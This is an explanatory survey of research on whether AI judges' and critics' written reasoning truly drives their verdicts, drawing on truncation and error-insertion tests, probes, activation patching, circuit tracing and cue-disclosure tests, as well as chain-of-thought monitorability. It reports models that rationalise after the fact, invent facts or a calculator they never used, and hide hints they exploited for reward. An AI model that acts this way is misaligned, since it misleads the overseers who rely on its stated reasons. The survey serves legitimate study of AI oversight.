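In *Beyond Length Scaling*, which distinguishes breadth from depth, Zhang and colleagues controlled the kind of reasoning by training versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge on different styles. In the broad style, the judge covered many criteria, while in the deep style it first solved the task itself and then judged the answers against its solution. A third version learned the broad style for matters of preference and the deep style for matters of correctness.

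| Judge after fine-tuning | Preference tasks | Correctness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured reasoning | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% |

Each style helped on one kind of task and hurt on the other. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the deep judge caught up with the broad one on preference tasks, at 71.0% each. The broad judge still trailed on correctness tasks, at 71.5% to the deep judge's 77.7%, while writing longer critiques, which averaged 824 tokens to the deep judge's 702.

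One of the paper's examples shows how extra criteria can mislead. Two answers to a chemistry question disagreed about which reaction was most likely. The broad judge chose the wrong answer, praising it for analysing all the options and including more detail. The deep judge solved the problem and chose correctly. The opposite failure occurred with a question in Japanese. The deep judge focused on the historical content and preferred an answer written in English, while the broad judge noticed the mismatch because language was one of its criteria.

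More criteria weren't always better, even for the broad style. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the criteria from four critiques, keeping only the ten most frequent gave more accurate verdicts than keeping them all. A critic that keeps adding checks to its critique may be adding noise.

Longer critiques can also be useful to a reader that has to act on them, which is separate from whether the verdict is right. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave critiques to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems that it had failed at every attempt. The model solved 7% of them after the one-line critique "The generated solution is incorrect", with or without the right answer added, and 55% after a step-by-step critique.

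The verdict was "incorrect" in all three conditions, so the improvement came from the reasons given for the verdict. But the step-by-step critiques differed from the one-line ones in content as well as length, and the experiment can't show how many of the extra words were needed. The advantage was also much smaller when the critiques were used in training. The model trained with step-by-step critiques averaged 47.1% across eight tests, compared with 44.6% for the one trained with one-line critiques.

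### Why accuracy doesn't establish faithfulness

Three very different judges scored about 84% on Subramanian's JudgeBench pairs. Qwen3.5-4B used thinking, typically more than 3,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 had reasoning switched off and d1-ultra is a decision model that cannot generate text. None of the three gave the overseer any reasons, because the experiment asked only for a verdict and a probability.

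If GPT-5.6 were asked to add a two-page critique after each of those verdicts, its accuracy would still be 84%, whether the critique described what had produced the verdict or was entirely a rationalisation.

The on/off experiments are good evidence that a judge's thinking sometimes affects its verdict. If thinking raises accuracy from 66% to 84%, it must have changed the verdict on at least 18 pairs in every 100. But these experiments test the thinking as a whole, so they don't show which steps mattered. They also don't show whether the thinking mattered at all for the many pairs the judge would have got right without it.

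Useful thinking also doesn't always reach the overseer. Chen and colleagues found that when a model's thinking text contained the flaw in a request, the answer didn't mention it 27% of the time. For requests that left out something essential, the figure was 73%. Longer thinking may have helped the model find the problem, but a person who read only the answer would not have learned of it.

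## Does the verdict depend on the written checks?

Switching a judge's thinking on and off shows that the thinking as a whole can change its verdicts. To test whether a particular check mattered, researchers edit that step in the written reasoning and ask the model for its answer again. If the verdict or the model's confidence in it changes, the step mattered; otherwise, it mattered little or not at all.

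Almost all of this research tests models that solve problems, such as maths questions, rather than critics that judge someone else's solution. The methods should carry over to critics, since they also write reasoning before giving an answer, but the percentages may not.

### How the tests work

Suppose a critic reviews the averaging function and writes this before its verdict:

1. An empty list returns 0, as the specification requires.
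2. For 2, 4, 9 the sum is 15.
3. 15 / 3 = 5, which matches the expected result.
4. So the function is correct.

In early answering, the experimenter cuts the text after line 1 and asks for the verdict, then cuts after line 2 and asks again, and so on. If the critic already answers "correct" after line 1, it didn't need to write out the arithmetic to reach that verdict.

To insert an error, the experimenter changes line 2 to "the sum is 12", deletes the lines after it, and lets the critic continue. The critic might write "12 / 3 = 4, which is wrong" and reject the function. It might also notice the error, or continue as though the sum in line 2 were still 15.

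The other edits are simpler. Deletion removes a step and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning, to test whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Filler replaces all the reasoning with dots, which give the critic extra tokens to compute with but contain no reasoning.

| Edit | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
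|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The critic needed something in the missing part | The critic didn't need the missing part, or it guessed, or it did the same work silently |
| Insert an error | The critic used the faulty step, though it may not have needed the original one | The critic ignored the step or noticed the error |
| Delete a step | The critic needed the step | The step was decorative, or another step did the same job |
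| Paraphrase | The exact wording mattered | The meaning was enough, or the critic ignored the text |
| Replace with filler | The content mattered, or the dots confused the critic | The critic can reach the verdict without readable reasoning |

Critics often have only two verdicts to choose from, which makes chance agreement common. If a critic answers "correct" 90% of the time, two unrelated verdicts from it will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Recording the critic's confidence is therefore better than recording only whether its verdict changed.

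### The first results

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions, and they truncated its written reasoning, inserted errors into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The first two columns below give roughly the share of cuts or inserted errors that changed the answer, averaged over positions in the text.

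| Task | Cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

On the science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, and the reasoning almost never changed its answer. On algebra, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When an error inserted into the reasoning changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

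The logic questions are unusual because reasoning often changed the model's answer but made it only one point more accurate, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed. Thinking may likewise have changed many verdicts, some for the better and some for the worse, for the judges that gained almost nothing from it on legal tasks.

Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain why the reasoning helped. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference either. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks, and models also depended on it less when an addition task was easier. Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one way reasoning can be unfaithful, and didn't regard any test as proof that it is faithful.

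The way a model organises its reasoning also affects how much its answer depends on that reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that errors in the reasoning changed the answer most often when the model split the question into sub-questions and answered each one separately, and least often when it used an ordinary chain of thought. A critic's verdict would probably depend more on its checks if it made each check in a separate call and based the verdict on the results than if it wrote a single continuous essay.

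### Scoring every step

Reasoning models often write something like "Wait, let me check that" and go back over their work, which researchers call an "aha moment". In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether these rechecks affect the answer. They devised a True-Thinking Score (TTS) for each sentence of a model's reasoning, and they applied it to models from 2026 in a later version of the paper.

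The procedure goes like this:

1. Let the model write its full reasoning, and record its final answer, y*.
2. Take one step, s, and the steps before it, C. Add the words "The final result is" straight after s and record the probability that the model gives to y*.
3. Make an altered step, s′, by shifting each number in s by up to 3. If s contains no numbers, delete it. Record the probability again.
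4. Shift the numbers in the earlier steps as well, which gives C′, and repeat the comparison between s and s′.

The score is the average size of the two differences:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The first difference measures necessity, or how much the model's answer depends on this step when the rest of the text supports that answer. The second measures sufficiency, or how far the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text no longer supports it.

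In an invented example with the averaging function, y* is "correct" and s is the line "15 / 3 = 5". When the earlier lines are intact, changing the 5 to a 7 lowers the critic's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97. When the earlier lines are altered, its confidence is 0.80 with the true line and 0.30 with the false one. The score is ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. A test that measured only necessity would use just the 0.01 difference and classify this step as decorative.

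Zhao and colleagues treat steps scoring 0.005 or less as decorative. By that measure, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH, a set of competition problems, were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. On harder competition problems, only 6.4% of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored above 0.3.

Some of the decorative steps were rechecks. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then wrote out a check. When the researchers altered the numbers so that the check no longer worked, the model's confidence in cot x changed by less than a hundred-billionth. Calculations were the largest group of decorative steps, and verification steps were among the rest. This breakdown covers only decorative steps, so it doesn't show what share of all self-verification is decorative.

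Another experiment looked at rechecks that should have changed the answer. The researchers corrupted the earlier reasoning, kept a later self-verification that was correct, and selected the cases where the model still answered wrongly. They then edited the model's internal activity during the verification steps to resemble its activity on high-scoring steps. At best, this led to the right answer in about 51% of those cases. So at least half of these checks contained what the model needed to correct itself, but it didn't use them without the edit.

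If low-scoring steps do nothing, removing them should barely affect a model's accuracy. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's reasoning preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Nemotron3-Nano, trained on its own reasoning with the low-scoring half removed, still solved 88% of the MATH problems, and its average output length fell by one third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper mistakenly calls this a 66% reduction).

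The score probably underrates early steps. It measures how a step affects an answer the model must give immediately after it, and early in a hard problem the model may have no good answer with or without the step. "Let x be the side length" could score close to zero even if it is essential twenty lines later. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as greedy and say it may miss some causal pathways, so I would treat the percentages as rough, and more likely too high than too low.

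### Steps matter more on hard tasks

Decorative reasoning seems to be most common where the task is easy for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. If the model carried on to the right answer as though nothing had happened, they called it bypass. If it pointed out the error and recovered, they called it self-correction, and if it followed the error to a wrong answer, error propagation. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

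| Test | Accuracy before editing | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most trustworthy. Jia and Mu used a model judge to separate bypass from self-correction, and they could move the bypass share of the recovered answers anywhere between 4% and 89% by rewording the judge's instructions. Human annotators also found less error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard than the automatic labels did. In a random sample, they put it at 24%, compared with 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and the other two datasets is smaller, but their order is the same.

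These tests differ in more than difficulty. For instance, the researchers changed numbers on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two. When they inserted false statements into GSM8K reasoning, error propagation was still only 6.5%. The cleanest comparison is within MMLU, where every subject has the same format and the same kinds of edit. Error propagation across those subjects ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a subject called global facts.

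Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with more error propagation throughout. The pattern was less clear in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, where errors propagated in 5% of cases on GSM8K, 3% on MMLU and 17% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, so current critic models could behave differently from all three.

If critics follow the same pattern, most of a long account of checks on a four-line averaging function will have no effect on the verdict, while an account of checks on a difficult proof may contain the steps that settled it. Critics also write longer reasoning for hard items. A critic's verdict could therefore depend most on its reasoning when that reasoning is longest, but because the items are hard, not because the reasoning is long. Asking the critic to write more about the averaging function wouldn't make its verdict depend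 on the extra text.

Difficulty is relative to the model, so a step that one model needs can be unnecessary for its successor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models' performance without a chain of thought improves as their perplexity falls (that is, as they get better at predicting text). Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports from its own testing that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

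As models solve more tasks without writing out their steps, they will need those steps less often. But a model that can do without the steps may still use them, and OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can learn what a model is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. The two results are compatible because more thinking can reveal more about a given model, even though each new generation needs less of it for the same task.

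### When an unchanged verdict is misleading

A check can support a verdict even if deleting it doesn't change the verdict. For example, if a critic runs the tests and also traces 2, 4, 9 by hand, either check still supports the verdict when the other is deleted. Deleting them one at a time would therefore make it seem that neither matters.

The usual scoring rule for the filler test doesn't account for this possibility. In Zaman and Srivastava's description, reasoning scores 1 if replacing it with three dots changes the answer, and 0 ("unfaithful") if it doesn't. A critic that can judge a four-line function correct without written reasoning will score 0, even if it then traces the input carefully and honestly.

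Experimenters can partly address overlap between checks by deleting the overlapping ones together. The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score also helps, because it tests a step after weakening the steps that might duplicate it. And if the low-scoring steps had mostly duplicated each other, deleting half of all the steps at once should have done more damage than it did in the pruning experiment.

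None of this stops a model from working silently. It still has the problem in its context and may be able to solve it internally by the same method it writes down, so a decorative step may accurately describe work the model did elsewhere. Jia and Mu accept that a high rate of bypass is consistent with faithful reasoning in this sense. I think this objection is a good reason not to call such text unfaithful, but it doesn't show that the text settled the verdict.

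Another objection is that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, which could bias the results in either direction. A model might ignore an inserted error because it looks out of place, making its answer seem less dependent on its reasoning than it is. The odd text might also confuse the model, making the answer seem more dependent than it is. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly on two tasks when they replaced the reasoning with dots, and suggested that such text was rare in the model's training data.

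Jia and Mu agree that their edits are unnatural, but point out that models increasingly work from text they didn't write, such as tool outputs and retrieved documents. They also varied the size of their numerical edits and found that size changed error propagation by four points at most. For a critic that can run code, an experimenter can avoid much of the problem by changing the test output from "passed" to "failed", because critics see failed tests all the time.

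The third objection is that a check confirming a right answer shouldn't change the verdict, so it is fairer to make the check fail than to remove it. The altered trigonometric recheck no longer worked, but the model's confidence hardly changed, which suggests that the verdict didn't depend on the recheck. But a sensible reader might also dismiss a garbled line of algebra after a sound derivation. A plain statement that the check had failed would have been a better test.

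Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so their results leave out wrong initial verdicts. Those are the cases where an overseer most needs to know whether the written checks produced the verdict.

### Tests on models that give verdicts

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) ran this kind of test on a task much closer to critique. The model, LLaDA-8B, receives a factual claim with some evidence, judges whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, and writes a short justification.

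Unlike the models discussed so far, LLaDA is a masked diffusion model. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, using whatever it has already filled in on both sides. It may therefore write the verdict before the justification, even when the verdict appears second.

Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA filled in the verdict within its first few steps. Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had written a set share of the text. Accuracy fell from 86.2% with no delay to 79.2% when half the text had to come first, and to 71.9% when 90% did. The model often had the right verdict early on but switched to a wrong one as it wrote more.

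The next experiment also suggests that the justification is a rationalisation. Devasier filled in the wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56% the model defended the wrong verdict or otherwise failed to correct it, usually through bad logic and sometimes by inventing facts. For example, when it had to call a true claim about the date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation "refuted", it made up a different date, although the evidence contained no dates.

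Devasier then gave these corrupted justifications back to the model, hid giveaway words such as "true" and "false", and left only the verdict blank. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model received justifications written by people. The 57.3% combines 17.2% on supported claims with 73.4% on refuted ones, which implies that about 71% of the claims were refuted. A critic that answered "refuted" every time would therefore have scored higher than the model did.

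The verdict can settle before the justification in normal use and still depend heavily on it in the last experiment, because the order is different. In normal use, the model already has its verdict when it writes most of the justification, so those words come too late to affect it. In the last experiment, Devasier put the justification first, and the model used it. A corruption test can therefore show that a critic would follow bad reasons if it had them, but not that the reasons it displayed produced its verdict.

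This problem is less likely with an ordinary model that writes its reasons before its verdict, because the reasons are already in its context when it computes the verdict. It may still have settled on the verdict before writing the reasons. Devasier also asked two ordinary models for the verdict and the reasons in both orders, and the order made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the reasons first, while Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% and 88.0%. Qwen3-8B had thinking switched on, so it had reasoned before it wrote either.

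Another way to test a critic is to leave its text alone and remove part of what it is supposed to check. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, gave six vision-language models several of their own answers to geometry questions and had them choose the best one, both with and without the picture. Two of the models chose more accurately without the picture, and for the other four it improved accuracy by less than a point. If one of these models claimed to have checked the picture, we would have little reason to believe that the picture had helped. The prompt also required replies in the form "I choose response [number] because", so the reasons in the reply came after the verdict and can't have produced it.

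An ordinary critic with a separate block of thinking text can end up in much the same position. It writes its critique after the thinking has finished, so its verdict may already be settled, even if the critique puts it in the last line. For the small DeepSeek model, Jia and Mu altered only steps it wrote after its thinking block. They attribute its low error propagation to a habit of self-verification learned in training, but the thinking may already have settled the answer. To find out which checks a critic's verdict depended on, somebody would have to edit the thinking text, and then see whether the steps that affected the verdict appear in the critique that the overseer reads.

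## What a model's internal activity shows about its verdict

Researchers who have a critic model's weights can look for computation that the model doesn't write out, which editing its text can't reveal. They look in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token.

### Probes and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for a critic, they could run the critic on several hundred functions, save the activations h at one layer just before each verdict, and label each function correct or incorrect. The probe learns weights w and a constant b for the formula

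p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The critic itself doesn't change. If the probe can then label functions it has never seen, the activations contain information about correctness.

Activation patching changes the model's internal activity instead of reading it. Experimenters run the critic twice, for example on the averaging function and on a version without the empty-list lines. They copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the verdict changes from "correct" to "incorrect". Steering and ablation are related methods. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, and ablation removes a direction or switches off a component.

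Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims that such experiments might support:

1. Information about the right verdict can be decoded from the activations.
2. Editing the activations changes the verdict.
3. The judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

A model's activations can contain information that the model didn't use to reach its verdict. For example, a probe might detect from a critic's activations that a function crashes on an empty list, even though the critic approved the function because of the lead engineer's comment. Changing the verdict by editing the activations doesn't show that the model originally used the information either, because the edit can affect the verdict through a process that wouldn't otherwise have occurred.

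### Fifty judges that preferred the worse answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. They ran each judge on every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts | 0.456 |
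| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, but trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The judges did worse than chance, while a probe on the same activations was right about 85% of the time. But the shorter answer is usually the better one on this test, so a probe could score nearly as well by detecting length. After the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probe scored 0.686. That figure is more informative than the 85%, and it is well above the 0.507 from shuffled labels.

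Even that figure doesn't mean the judges had the right answer and withheld it, because the probe may have found a useful way to combine information that the judges never combined. The probe learned from human labels for this benchmark, which the judges never saw, and a probe trained on LLMBar failed when the researchers applied it unchanged to another benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram deliberately avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer.

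The probe's advantage also depends on the test. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts quality, the probe scored 0.548 and the verdicts 0.545. The probe also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

For the second claim, the researchers used activation patching on 41 of the judges. They reran each comparison with the two answers swapped, copied activations from that run into the original at ten different depths, and recorded the shallowest depth at which most verdicts flipped. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network. They also applied each model's own output step to its intermediate layers and found that the verdict could first be read directly at about 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching flipped most verdicts at an earlier layer than the one where the verdict became readable. The middle layers therefore seem to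 hold information that determines the verdict before the output step can decode it. The 0.58 figure is approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths and used only 8 to 12 pairs of items per judge.

Some of the judges' biases depended on parts of the network that the researchers could find and weaken. Switching off the few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing the activity that represented length moved the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. This did not improve the judges' agreement with people, so reducing length bias doesn't necessarily improve a judge's choices.

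Identifying the components behind the biased effect required switching components off and measuring what changed. A common shortcut estimates each component's direct contribution to the output, but its rankings correlated at only 0.31 with the measured effects. The shortcut misses indirect contributions, which made up 82% of the biased effect.

These experiments support the first two claims, and Mukherjee and Sitaram say the third remains open. They also found almost no correlation (0.06) between how early a patch could flip a judge's verdict and how much the probe improved on that verdict.

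### When the verdict changes but the judgement doesn't

A judge can also give a misleading verdict because it handles the question badly. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and then "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answers. A probe trained on the first question had an AUROC of 0.815 on that question but only 0.650 on the second. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

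To repair the probe, they subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under another, keeping the input the same. Across many inputs, the differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which they call the expression subspace. If the columns of E are those directions, the repaired probe uses the weights

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

which ignore activity along them. Its score on the negated question was 0.802. Finding E required no labels for which answers were right.

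In another test, the researchers trained the probe to predict the model's own verdicts on the ordinary question. They then applied the repaired probe to activations from the negated question, in cases where the model's two answers contradicted each other. The probe still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. In these cases, the model's internal judgement seems to have stayed the same while its answer to the negated question misstated it.

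The method creates some of this stability by discarding whatever changes with the instruction. But removing random directions, or the directions that best identified the instruction, did not fix the probe. The researchers also excluded the negated correctness question from the data they used to find E.

Steering provided evidence for the second claim. When Jang and colleagues added the original probe's direction to a middle layer, the models shifted towards "correct", whereas random directions had essentially no effect. They describe their result as a separation within the activations and leave the mechanism for later work.

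The gap between the original probe's scores on the ordinary and negated questions appeared late in the network. At half depth, the scores were 0.786 and 0.783. At 0.9 of the depth, they were 0.813 and 0.632.

### Depth within a token is not time within a critique

Both studies read or edit the judge's internal activity around the point where it gives its verdict. Depth in these studies means progress through the model's layers for one token, not progress through a critique.

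Suppose a critic with 40 layers writes a 3,000-token critique and then its verdict. A depth of 0.58 corresponds to about layer 23. The critic has written all 3,000 tokens before layer 1 starts to process the position that produces the verdict. If a patch at layer 23 flips the verdict, the deciding factor could still be the first sentence of the critique, the last check, or something the critique never mentions.

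*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this problem with a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field. The verdict token mostly copied a conclusion the judge had already written, so the token's probabilities were weak evidence of how the judge had chosen between the options.

Activity just before the verdict can still be informative. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small judge models write brief reasoning and a confidence score before choosing between two answers. A probe on the activations at the end of that text predicted whether the judge would choose differently if the answers were swapped, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. It did better than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence with its choice, its output probabilities and the lengths of the answers. An overseer would want to know that swapping the answers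 could change the verdict, and the stated confidence doesn't fully convey this. But the probe measures the activations only once, after the judge has finished reasoning.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested how well the final answers of five small models could be predicted from their activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The tasks resembled a critic's, such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For sentences that might contain an anachronism, the AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model. For logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

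Steering the activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the written reasoning then changed to support the new answer. In one case, the reasoning falsely stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed. Steering had much less effect on a reasoning model.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, a decision much like a critic's choice of whether to run the tests. They could predict the decision before the model wrote any thinking text, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both of their reasoning models. The prediction became less accurate about 5% of the way into the thinking, but was nearly perfect by the end.

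At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool could only set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation, justified acting anyway, and set the volume to 100.

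A verdict can be predictable before the model has reached it, so predicting it early doesn't establish that these models decide first and make up their reasons afterwards. Anybody who saw four lines of correct code could predict that a competent critic would approve them, even if the critic hadn't started. Both teams kept pushing the activations while the model wrote, so the steering results show that the direction affects the answer at some point during the process, but not when the model decides.

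*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each model's reasoning, it compared three ways of predicting the final multiple-choice answer: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and having a separate model predict the answer from only the text so far.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate from the start, well before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. In one MMLU response, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the same answer stayed above 90%. In another, its reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed.

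Written reconsiderations and other turning points were about twice as common, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence started or fell below 90% as in those where it stayed at or above 90%. So they aren't merely decorative in general. But Boppana and colleagues couldn't establish that any particular reconsideration caused a particular shift in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow these shifts, while for GPT-OSS turning points tended to precede them. The pattern also changed with how many steps apart a turning point and a shift could be and still count as close together.

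### A calculation that ran backwards

Circuit tracing gets closer to the third claim, at least for short pieces of text. It identifies interpretable features in a model's activity and maps how they influence one another and the next word. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do internally, along with a suggested answer.

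The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. A trace of its internal activity showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested answer and the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the model's steps led to that answer instead.

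A reader would see an ordinary calculation in the right order. A critic could likewise start from "approved" in the lead engineer's comment and write a trace of the code that ends in the expected output.

Without the hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the trace matched the written steps.

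Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. A calculation missing from a trace is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears in it. In 2025, people needed a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt with tens of words, and a long critique can run to thousands of words.

### Reading the predicted verdict after each check

A probe takes little enough compute to run throughout a long critique, so researchers could follow a critic's predicted verdict from one stated check to the next. Boppana and colleagues come closest to this, but their models were answering questions. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of critics.

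The experimenters would train the probe to predict the critic's own final verdict, whether or not it is right, from any point in the text. They would take a reading before the first check and another after each one. Here are invented readings for two critics that both approve the averaging function with the same written checks:

| Point in the text | Critic A: predicted chance of "correct" | Critic B: predicted chance of "correct" |
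|---|---|---|
| Before the first check | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| After reading the specification | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| After tracing 2, 4, 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| After running the tests | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| After considering the empty list | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Critic A's predicted verdict changes mainly when the critic traces the input, so that check may well have settled the verdict. Critic B's predicted verdict barely changes, so its critique could be either a rationalisation or an honest recheck.

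Changing the test result from "passed" to "failed" would help separate these possibilities, as it does when only the final verdict is recorded. The experimenters could also leave the text unchanged and replace only the activations at the tokens that report the test result with those from a run in which the tests failed. If the verdict changed, that would show that information at that point in the critique can affect the final decision.

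The experiment may need a probe that pools activity across many tokens. Boppana and colleagues needed one for their long texts, where simple probes on a single token performed near chance. The readings would have to start with the thinking text. The experiment would also need a comparison predictor that sees only the code, because a critic that approves 90% of what it reviews is easy to predict even without evidence that it has reached a decision.

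The same set-up could test the effect of length. The experimenters could ask one critic for five checks of a function and then for fifteen. If the predicted verdict stops changing after the fourth check both times, and reversing the results of the later checks doesn't change the final verdict, the ten extra checks gave the overseer more to read without adding anything that contributed to the verdict.

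This experiment requires the critic's activations, so an overseer who can only use the critic through a company's website or API couldn't run it. The critic's developer could, and so could anyone using an open-weight critic.

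## Do critiques disclose what moved the verdict, and does length help?

An overseer who can't inspect a critic's activations can still test whether its critiques report what moved its verdicts. The overseer plants an item that shouldn't matter, checks whether the verdict changes, and then looks for the item in the critique. If the verdict changed and the critique doesn't mention the item, it has left out something important, so the third claim in "faithful" is false.

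### How a cue test works

Researchers call the planted item a cue or a hint. Suppose the averaging function lacks the two lines that handle an empty list. The test goes like this:

1. The critic reviews the function several times and usually answers "incorrect".
2. The experimenter adds the comment "approved by the lead engineer" and changes nothing else. Python ignores comments, so the function still fails on an empty list.
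3. The critic reviews the new version several times. If it now usually answers "correct", the comment moved the verdict.
4. The experimenter reads the new critiques and counts how many give the comment as a reason.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = moved verdicts whose critique names the cue / all moved verdicts

Verdicts that stayed the same don't count, because a cue that had no effect gives the critic nothing to disclose.

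*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the features. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models that write thinking text, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes raised disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

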